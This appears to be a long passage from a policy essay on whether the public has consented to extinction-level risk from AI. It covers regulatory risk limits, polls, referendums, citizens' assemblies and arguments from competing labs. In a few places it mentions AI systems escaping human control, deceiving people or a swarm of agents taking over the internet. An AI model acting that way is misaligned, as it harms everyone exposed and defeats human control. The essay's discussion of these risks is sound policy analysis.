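The HSE and the NRC wrote these limits mainly for people who live near something dangerous. A limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many people are exposed. If 5,000 people live around a chemical plant and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from it each year, the plant will kill about one of them every two years. If eight billion people face the same risk, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year.

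The HSE's limit also applies to one plant at a time. Few people live beside five dangerous plants, but everyone is exposed to the risk from every AI developer. If five companies each imposed the maximum risk the limit allows, a person's total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year.

Extinction would also kill everyone at once, leaving no survivors to learn from the mistake and no later generations. Regulators are already stricter about accidents that kill many people together. The HSE regards an accident that could kill 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 2% risk of extinction over ten years averages ten times that limit, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is stricter still, lowering the tolerated chance a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

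Nobody designed these rules for extinction, and they give odd results when applied to it. If the HSE's tolerated chance fell only in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion a year, well below the chance of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Someone who judges a risk by each person's prospects, as Frick does, could also deny that a risk is worse when everyone shares it. The nurse loses her life whether or not everyone else dies with her. This disagreement matters for a risk of, say, 1 in 100,000 a year, which the HSE might tolerate from a chemical plant, but not for a risk of 1 in 500, which is too high even judged by her prospects alone.

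### Evidence from the companies

Any regulator would have to get much of its evidence from the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials didn't fully understand a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI auditors could have a similar problem. Under the Illinois law, the company pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble.

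Kelsey relied on Merrell's data too, but she could judge it for herself, ask for more and refuse approval until she got it. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough skilled staff and access to the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. If Congress wants to use private auditors anyway, it can at least monitor them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had Congress's own auditor report each year on the private auditors' independence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section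 by Section* (2026).

Companies can influence the rules as well as the evidence. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. The Commerce Department may not resist such pressure well. Bullock writes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety and serves at the president's pleasure. Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

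### Risks that nobody can measure

Numerical limits aren't much use if nobody can tell whether a model meets them. Häggström doubts that developers' tests can show this, and the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that testers still can't tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. Even nuclear engineers, who can study pumps and valves with long records of failure, have found risk hard to estimate. In January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, the NRC withdrew its support for the summary of its own main study of reactor risk, partly because the study had understated the uncertainty.

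Häggström would make the company prove its case, just as the FDA can refuse a drug without showing that it is dangerous. If no AI company could show that its next system's risk was below the limit, none would get a license. The companies would object that this amounts to a ban, and for the most capable systems it might well be one for some years, but not knowing whether a product could kill everyone is a poor reason to approve it.

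An agency could instead base its limits on things it can measure, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether officials can shut it down. This is more practical and would probably prevent some disasters. But a license would then mean that the model had passed certain tests, and the public still wouldn't have accepted any particular chance of catastrophe.

A regulator might not need a precise estimate to see that a risk is too high. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that LeCun is right and the danger is negligible, and a 10% chance that Hubinger is right and the risk is 10% over ten years. The overall risk is then 1% over ten years, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the HSE's limit. The regulator would have to be 99% sure of LeCun's view just to bring the risk down to the limit. This calculation doesn't settle how confident the regulator should be, and two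 honest regulators could disagree about that. But experts would have to disagree much less than they do for their disagreement to support a company's case for approval.

### Approval as a shield

Approval can also protect a company more than it protects the public. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst during surgery. The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of the device blocked the claims, because state courts couldn't demand more safety than the FDA had. An AI company with a license might argue that any harm was the regulator's mistake, and the regulator might blame the company's evidence.

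Congress can prevent this by stating in law that approval is no defense. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms would give a company's other duties real consequences, but that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent break-ins and other accidents after which someone can still sue. It gives them much less reason to prevent extinction, or disasters too large for a company to pay for. Congress faced the second problem with nuclear power in 1957. Insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of an accident, so Congress capped what the industry would owe, and the cap still exists. If Congress did the same for AI, companies would have both a license and a limit on what they owe, and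 the people exposed to the risk would bear any losses above that limit.

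## Whether polls, ballots and citizens' panels could count

Neither Congress nor any American regulator has said how much catastrophic risk from AI the public must bear, but pollsters asked Americans about the danger many times in 2026. If most people clearly favored building superintelligence, a company could claim public backing without waiting for a law, and if most opposed it, critics could say that companies were defying the public.

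### What people have told pollsters

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans chose "too fast." About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

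Other pollsters asked more directly about the end of humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). A Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 62% of registered voters feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% in the same poll thought the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. About two-thirds of the people POLITICO polled saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according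 to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Someone could give any of these answers and still want companies to carry on. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked voters more directly about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It found that 58% were opposed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) also reports that 61% expected people to keep little or no control over such a system.

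| Poll | Who answered | When, in 2026 | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | September 24–28 | The Associated Press and NORC |
| Quinnipiac | Adults | Published September 30 | Quinnipiac University |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Registered voters | Six days ending October 5 | Reuters |
| POLITICO | Adults | Published mid-September | POLITICO |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Late September | Bryson Gillette |

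Advocacy groups also commission polls. The AI Policy Institute, which works to persuade policymakers that the public needs to oversee AI, polled 3,969 likely voters in eight states (*New Polling*, 2026). In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 60% favored outlawing AI smarter than humans, and 87% favored a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. News organizations and a university have found much the same worries, which weakens the case for discounting these results because of who paid for them. AP-NORC (2026) lists only The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, as funders of its poll.

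Far less is known about what the rest of the world thinks. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. The question didn't mention extinction. Only 12% of Kenyans said they had heard a lot about AI, so a poll there might reveal little about whether people accept a danger that few have had a chance to consider.

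### Why an opinion isn't permission

Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she would be willing to have heart surgery. A surgeon could not treat that answer as consent to operate on her. She was describing her attitude and had no reason to think anything would happen to her as a result. People who answer polls about AI are in the same position. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed about its poll, said he could do nothing to control the technology.

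Poll answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 1940 experiment, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Among those with an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, though the two answers mean the same thing. Asking whether the government should "forbid" superintelligence might also produce a different majority than asking whether it should "allow" it. Fox News warns readers of its AI poll that question wording and order can influence the results.

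Support for pausing AI probably depends on which options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. Many people who say yes to a pause may prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

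Questions about competition vary in the same way. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI, and 81% chose safety, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, without mentioning safety, and 43% said extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important. A campaigner and a company could each honestly cite the poll that suits them.

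Headlines can exaggerate opinions further. People in the POLITICO poll saw a moderate risk, which became fear in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and terror in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). People may see a moderate risk of a car crash without being too afraid to get into the car.

Many respondents also know little about the subject. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), 31% of Americans, and 46% of independents, had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. The program gives people a short briefing on AI's benefits and the concerns about it before asking their views, which makes their answers better informed but doesn't make them decisions. A lack of knowledge doesn't by itself keep people's answers from counting, since elections count the votes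 of people who know very little.

People also change their minds. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. Concern has since risen to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. If poll results counted as permission, companies might have had it from liberals in 2023 and lost it since, without anyone holding a vote or telling them.

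### Whether opposition counts for more than support

Critics of AI companies often cite majority opposition as a reason to stop, but few of them would accept majority support as a reason to go on. There is a good argument for this apparent inconsistency when the risk is grave. In Häggström's taxi, two votes against the jump are enough to stop the driver, but two votes for it don't entitle him to endanger the third passenger. If 58% of American adults had favored superintelligence and everyone else had refused, going ahead would have exposed more than 110 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults to a danger they had refused.

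People also usually need to know more to give valid permission than to refuse it. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate, but she can leave him alone even if his refusal is uninformed. So poll respondents' ignorance weakens a company's claim to their support more than it weakens their objections.

In medicine, if a patient refuses treatment that would save his life, doctors check more carefully than usual that he understands what he is doing. If Bostrom is right that delaying AI would lead to many deaths, the public's refusal deserves the same care, and a quick answer to a pollster isn't enough.

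The argument also assumes that the companies are doing something to the people who object. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriages between Black and white people. That was no reason for any couple to stay apart, because the marriage endangered nobody else. If LeCun is right that the risk of doom is small, the 58% are objecting to something closer to an ordinary business. They could still ask legislators to restrict it, but their disapproval wouldn't show that the companies were wronging them.

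An opinion poll doesn't overrule a legislature, even when the risk is grave. A well-informed law on AI risk could bind people who had told pollsters they disliked it. But no such law exists yet, so the poll results don't conflict with one.

Polls are most useful for testing what companies say about the public. A company that claims implied or hypothetical consent is making a claim about people's attitudes, so polls of those attitudes can count against it. A company can't easily argue that Americans have accepted superintelligence by using ChatGPT if most American voters say they oppose companies building it. The 58% figure comes from one survey of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, so other pollsters would need to repeat the question before anyone relied heavily on the result.

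### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

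The statement treats opposition and support differently, as the taxi example suggests it should. Lifting the ban would take strong public support, so indifference would be enough to keep it. Lifting it would also require the scientists' agreement, so even an enthusiastic public couldn't authorize a system that scientists thought unsafe.

It doesn't explain how anyone would measure buy-in. A poll would be the easiest way, but the institute's own survey shows why a poll might be an easy test to pass. Many people who want a pause until AI is proven safe presumably have no objection to it afterward. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, public support might rise by itself, and requiring buy-in would add little to requiring scientific agreement. The companies would also have a strong reason to pay for advertising until poll support was high enough.

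"Strong" could mean many things too. In 2005 British Columbia held a referendum on a new way of electing its legislature, and the reform failed with 57.7% of the vote because it needed 60%. It would be odd to accept a smaller majority for superintelligence than for a change in a province's voting system.

It is also unclear whose support counts. Strong support among Americans would not amount to support from the rest of the world, and a worldwide figure could hide overwhelming opposition in particular countries.

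A binding referendum would be closer to permission than a poll, since voters would know that their answer had consequences. But the United States has never held a national referendum, and its Constitution provides no way to hold a binding one. Congress could ask for an advisory vote, or make public support a condition in a law and set the question, the threshold and the number of repeat votes in advance. Setting them in advance matters because Rugg's experiment shows how much whoever writes the question can affect the answer.

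The statement leaves "buy-in" vague, which is understandable in a text that is a few lines long and was never meant to be a statute. The vagueness probably helped people as different as Bannon and Wozniak to sign. They may agree that the public should decide without agreeing on what would count as its decision.

### Voting on data centers and on Congress

The binding votes that some Americans cast about AI in 2026 concerned the data centers that house it. In Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city, the developer Vantage is building a huge data center campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In April voters there approved a rule requiring the city to get their permission before offering developers large tax incentives. The rule came too late to affect the campus. In Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, the city council put a ban on data centers on the June ballot.

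Unlike the polls, these votes could change what officials and companies were allowed to do. But the measures dealt with taxes and land use. A resident might vote against a data center because of electricity bills, noise or a fear of extinction, and the result wouldn't show which. Such opposition is widespread. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of voters and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers. But even if every voter in Monterey Park had favored the ban, companies could have trained the same models elsewhere, leaving the city's residents in as much danger as before.

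In the midterm elections on November 3, voters chose the people who could decide the matter. The elections came closer than most to what Häggström asks for, because AI risk had been in the news for months beforehand. According to the AP, data centers had a prominent role in major races. Money from the industry also had a prominent role. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI and has backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favors regulation.

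Still, voters had to choose among candidates who also held views on prices, immigration and the war with Iran. According to 蕃新聞, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned of AI's dangers for years, told Reuters that AI was not most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be. The parties didn't offer a clear choice on AI either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

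Voters who wanted to stop superintelligence, or to speed it up, often had no obvious way to vote for that. The new members of Congress can claim a mandate to legislate, but they can't claim that voters accepted a 2% chance of extinction, because nobody asked voters that question.

### Eight citizens of Cambridge

In 1976 the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a dispute much like the one over AI. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert genes from one organism into another. Some biologists at Harvard and MIT feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause a new disease. Others thought the danger was tiny. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments. It later extended the halt.

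The city manager then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise the city. None of its eight members did recombinant DNA research. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating oil business. The others included a nun who worked at a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer, a community activist and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. They spent more than 100 hours on the subject over about four months. Scientists on both sides testified, and the board had them question each other.

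In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under federal safety guidelines and some stricter rules of its own, such as better training and checks on whether altered organisms could survive outside the laboratory. The council made the main recommendations law that February and set up a biohazards committee to oversee the work. The ordinance also covered private companies, whereas the federal guidelines applied only to federally funded research. The epidemic that critics feared never happened, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry.

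The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks." Its members spent months becoming informed, but most of the city's roughly 100,000 residents did not, so it would be a stretch to say that the citizenry as a whole accepted the risk. Residents instead got a recommendation from neighbors who had no stake in the research, and a binding decision by councillors they could vote out.

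The Cambridge case answers the complaint that ordinary people can't understand a technical risk well enough to judge it, and it shows that a review needn't end in a ban. But in Cambridge the riskier experiments stopped while the board did its work, and the council had the power to keep them stopped. AI companies continue to train new models while people discuss whether they should, and no city could stop them by itself.

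Even in Cambridge, the permission didn't come from everyone at risk. A new disease wouldn't have stayed within the city limits, and people in Boston, just across the river, had no seats on the board and no votes for the council. Their complaint was a smaller version of the one the nurse in Nairobi has about Congress.

### Assemblies chosen by lottery

Some reformers would give a decision like the one in Cambridge to people chosen by lottery. In a consent assembly on AI, perhaps 100 people who matched the population by age, sex and region would hear evidence over several weekends and then approve or refuse a project on behalf of everyone else. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that such assemblies should have real legislative power, since they look more like the public than elected politicians do and don't depend on donors.

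A panel chosen by lottery must be fairly large to reflect public opinion reliably. Suppose 58% of the public opposes superintelligence. In a randomly chosen assembly of 100, opponents would fall short of a majority about one time in 15, before members had heard any evidence. In a board of eight, the size of the one in Cambridge, they would fall short about 45% of the time. Refusals can distort the result further if the people who accept the invitation are unusually interested in AI.

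Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is the best-known success. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's near-total ban and recommended a much more liberal law. In 2018, 66% of voters backed removing the ban from the constitution. The assembly clarified the choice and may have persuaded politicians to hold a referendum, but the whole electorate made the decision.

In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues that assemblies shouldn't decide on their own. Their members study an issue for weeks so that their views can develop, and they end up no longer thinking like the rest of the public. People who haven't heard the evidence would then have to defer to conclusions they might reject. The nurse could fairly ask why the views of 100 strangers should count as her agreement when she had no part in choosing them and can't vote them out.

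James Fishkin, who developed a similar method called deliberative polling, describes its results as what the public would think under good conditions. That makes it a careful test of hypothetical consent, and far better than a company's guess about what informed people would say. But as Dworkin's painting example shows, people haven't agreed to something just because they would have. The assembly's decision would be useful evidence for Congress, especially if the assembly refused the risk after hearing the companies' best arguments. If it approved the risk, Congress would still have to decide whether to act on its advice.

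An AI assembly would also have to choose its witnesses. In Cambridge, scientists who weren't involved in the research could study published work on bacteria, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. An assembly that couldn't demand documents might have to rely on whichever facts the companies chose to release.

### What companies have asked the public

AI companies have run their own experiments in public participation. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for teams to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The company said in its announcement that the experiments weren't meant to bind it, at least for the time being. The same year, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford gathered more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave.

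Anthropic went further by training a model on principles chosen by the public. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose their own principles and vote on other people's, and they cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the popular principles into a constitution, the written rules it uses in training, and found that about half of it overlapped with the company's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A small model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed less bias on a standard test.

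These exercises gave participants real influence over a product, more than most industries offer their customers. They also show that a company can collect considered views from large groups fairly cheaply. But each company chose the topic, picked the participants and kept the right to ignore the result. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could vote on whether a chatbot should be impartial, but not on whether Anthropic should keep building more powerful chatbots.

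## Whether holding back also needs the public's permission

A defender of AI companies can raise the same objection against critics who say the public never consented to the risk, because nobody has asked the public whether the companies should stop building AI either. A cancer patient who might be saved by a drug that AI helps discover has as much at stake as the nurse who refuses the risk. If the companies paused for five years, the patient could die waiting without having had a say.

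### The case that neither course has a mandate

Most of the argument comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The argument starts with the people who could die of such diseases if AI is delayed. It also holds that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will take their place, which may raise the risk for everyone. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers."

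If holding back, like building AI, exposes people to serious harm they haven't agreed to, anyone who demands the public's permission for building should also demand it for holding back. Neither course has that permission, so the lack of it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

Amodei doesn't draw this last conclusion. He also calls it reckless to build too fast, and writes that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology.

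People harmed by delay can have a real complaint. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters because people with AIDS were dying while the agency tested drugs that might have helped them. The FDA later let more patients take experimental drugs before approval. But those patients risked only their own lives, while the risk from superintelligence falls on everyone, so a cancer patient can't accept it for herself alone.

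Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't entitle AI companies to choose, just as a real estate agent doesn't get to decide whether to sell a house when its two heirs disagree. If neither going ahead nor holding back has a mandate, that is a reason to find someone who can give one.

### Withholding a benefit and creating a danger

Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to help them. In "Killing and Letting Die" (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. They may leave one other person to die elsewhere if they don't have time to save everyone. But they may not drive over him if he is trapped on the road to the five.

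A company that stops building AI is like rescuers who don't have time to save someone. If a drug company abandoned a promising cancer treatment tomorrow, patients might be furious, but the cancer, not the company, would kill them. Hardly anyone thinks the company would need the public's permission to give up the project. By contrast, a company that builds a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone creates a new danger.

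This reply is weaker against small risks. Ambulances speeding through crowded streets occasionally kill pedestrians, and people accept this because ambulances save many more lives. If the danger from AI were as small as LeCun believes, the difference between harming and failing to help wouldn't be enough reason to forbid imposing it.

This argument is even weaker as a defense of a ban. A government that bans AI research stops other people from helping the cancer patient, which is more like taking the rescuers' car keys than like failing to join them. Taking the keys is justified if the rescuers are about to run somebody over, so whether a ban is justified depends on how dangerous AI is.

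One company can stop by itself, but a joint slowdown may well need permission from a public body. American antitrust law ordinarily forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, partly because their customers would suffer. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI development face legal obstacles and would need the government's support.

### Delays that can't be undone

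A company that pauses can start again, but extinction is permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why this matters even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of permanent harm. Building it now is worth 20 units on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). Suppose also that a year of research would reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce the good from 100 units to 90. Waiting is worth 54 units on average (0.6 × 90), because people would build the system only if it was safe.

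Waiting has extra value only if people learn something in the meantime. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Studying the models of that time to prevent later ones from deceiving people would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

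A delay isn't reversible for the people who die during it. A defender of delay therefore has to show either that waiting would reduce the risk enough to outweigh the deaths Bostrom counts, or that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths because nobody would be left to recover from it.

Temporary restrictions can also last. American regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force 50 years later. But after a group of biologists asked their colleagues in July 1974 to stop certain genetic experiments, a conference agreed the following February to resume most of them with precautions. A ban on superintelligence could last as long as the flight ban, even if the evidence changed. If a dictatorship took the lead in AI during a pause, democracies might never regain it.

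### What to do until someone decides

Someone could accept these objections and still argue that companies should keep the choice open until a body with the right to make it decides. Courts often reason this way. A judge may order a developer not to demolish an old building before the trial, because a ruling to preserve it would have no effect once it was gone.

The industry has endorsed part of this idea. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to "have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). But the companies kept building more capable models before anyone had those tools, and if a system escaped human control first, it would be too late to slow down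 or pause.

An open-ended halt on AI lacks the safeguards of a temporary court order. A judge sets a trial date, and the person who asked for the order usually has to put up money in case it turns out to be a mistake. Without a deadline for deciding about AI, opponents could win by preventing a decision, much as the companies now benefit from Congress's inaction. A halt that expired unless legislators renewed it would be fairer, though it still couldn't compensate patients who died in the meantime.

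Nobody has voted for the principle of keeping choices open either. Some people would rather take a chance on a cure now than preserve a decision for later voters. But some rule has to apply until a legislature acts, and voters can more easily correct a rule that leaves them alive and in control.

### What a rival changes

None of these replies addresses the claim that someone else will build the technology anyway. A hypothetical example can separate what this claim implies about the size of the risk from what it implies about permission.

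Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are trying to build superintelligence, and whichever succeeds first determines what happens to everyone. Alder's system would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and Birch's would have a 20% chance. If both compete, they are equally likely to finish first.

| Who builds | Risk from Alder | Risk from Birch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
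| Alder alone | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Birch alone | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Both, if haste doubles the danger of each system | 5% | 20% | 25% |

Each company adds a risk of its own and halves the risk from the other. Alder's presence still lowers the total from 20% to 12.5%, while Birch's raises it from 5% to 12.5%. But Birch probably doesn't think it is the careless one. If each company believes its own system has a 5% risk and the other's 20%, both will stay in the race and say they are making the world safer, though at most one of them will be right.

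Competition may also make both companies hurry. If haste raises the danger of each system by more than 60%, Alder would make everyone safer by quitting. Amodei recognizes this tension in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI by setting an example that other companies copy, and that it can do this best when it is ahead. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

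Suppose Alder is right about both companies and nobody hurries. The nurse is then better off with Alder in the race than with Birch alone. That is a good reason for Alder to stay, and it might make staying permissible if there were no time to ask anyone. But the nurse still hasn't agreed to the 2.5% risk that Alder imposes on her.

A 1973 example from Bernard Williams shows what her agreement could add. A captain is about to have 20 captives shot, but offers to free 19 of them if a visitor named Jim will shoot one. The captives beg Jim to accept. Their plea doesn't change how many will die, but it makes it much easier to think that he is permitted to shoot. Similarly, if Alder makes everyone safer, it has a strong case to put to the public. Any permission it got would last only as long as Birch kept building.

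People might also ask a legislature with power over both companies for something neither can offer alone. It could stop Birch, cutting the risk to 5%, or stop both and remove it. So the rival argument is a much weaker reason for Congress to do nothing than for one company to carry on.

### Whether rivals would carry on

In February 2026, Anthropic used Alder's argument to explain why the new version of its safety policy removed its best-known promise. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that one developer pausing while others went on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe." According to Semafor, an executive told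 TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. These may be good reasons not to make a promise one can't keep, but they don't make it safer to continue. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it must publish reports on the risk from its models every three to six months. The public may therefore learn more about the danger, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's permission to make the promise or to withdraw it.

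In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September 12 he was calling for a slowdown. AI's growing ability to build its successors had changed his mind, as had the attack on Hugging Face, after which he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). According to Fortune, the executives wanted to let government regulation catch up.

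This support only slightly weakens the claim that rivals would carry on regardless. Altman said progress would still be rapid, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that he wasn't worried enough to delay his company's plans to go public. Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that outside evaluators can't restrain a company unless the government requires them. If a few executives agreed on how fast to develop AI, they would still be making that decision for everyone else.

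President Trump rejected the idea on September 13. He said the United States must keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen." A few days earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said more bluntly, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios). Trump has a better claim to speak for Americans than any AI executive, because they elected him. But he denied that the danger existed, so his reply can't count as accepting a stated risk on their behalf.

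It also isn't clear what China would do if the United States offered to slow down. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini 2026) reports that, the day after Trump's remarks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American warnings "fear-mongering." Each government can cite the other's attitude as a reason to continue. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, and compares the race to the Manhattan Project. That project began partly from fear of a German bomb, but it continued after it became clear, by late 1944, that Germany wasn't close to building one and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left.

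The campaign *Do not accept* answers the argument about rivals by citing Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built an enormous program. That violation is a good reason to check compliance, as a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China would do (Axios' *First look* (2026)). But it is a poor reason to copy the rival, since developing more biological weapons would not have made Americans safer. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, objected to similar reasoning about the AI race, that "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

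### Putting the choice to Congress

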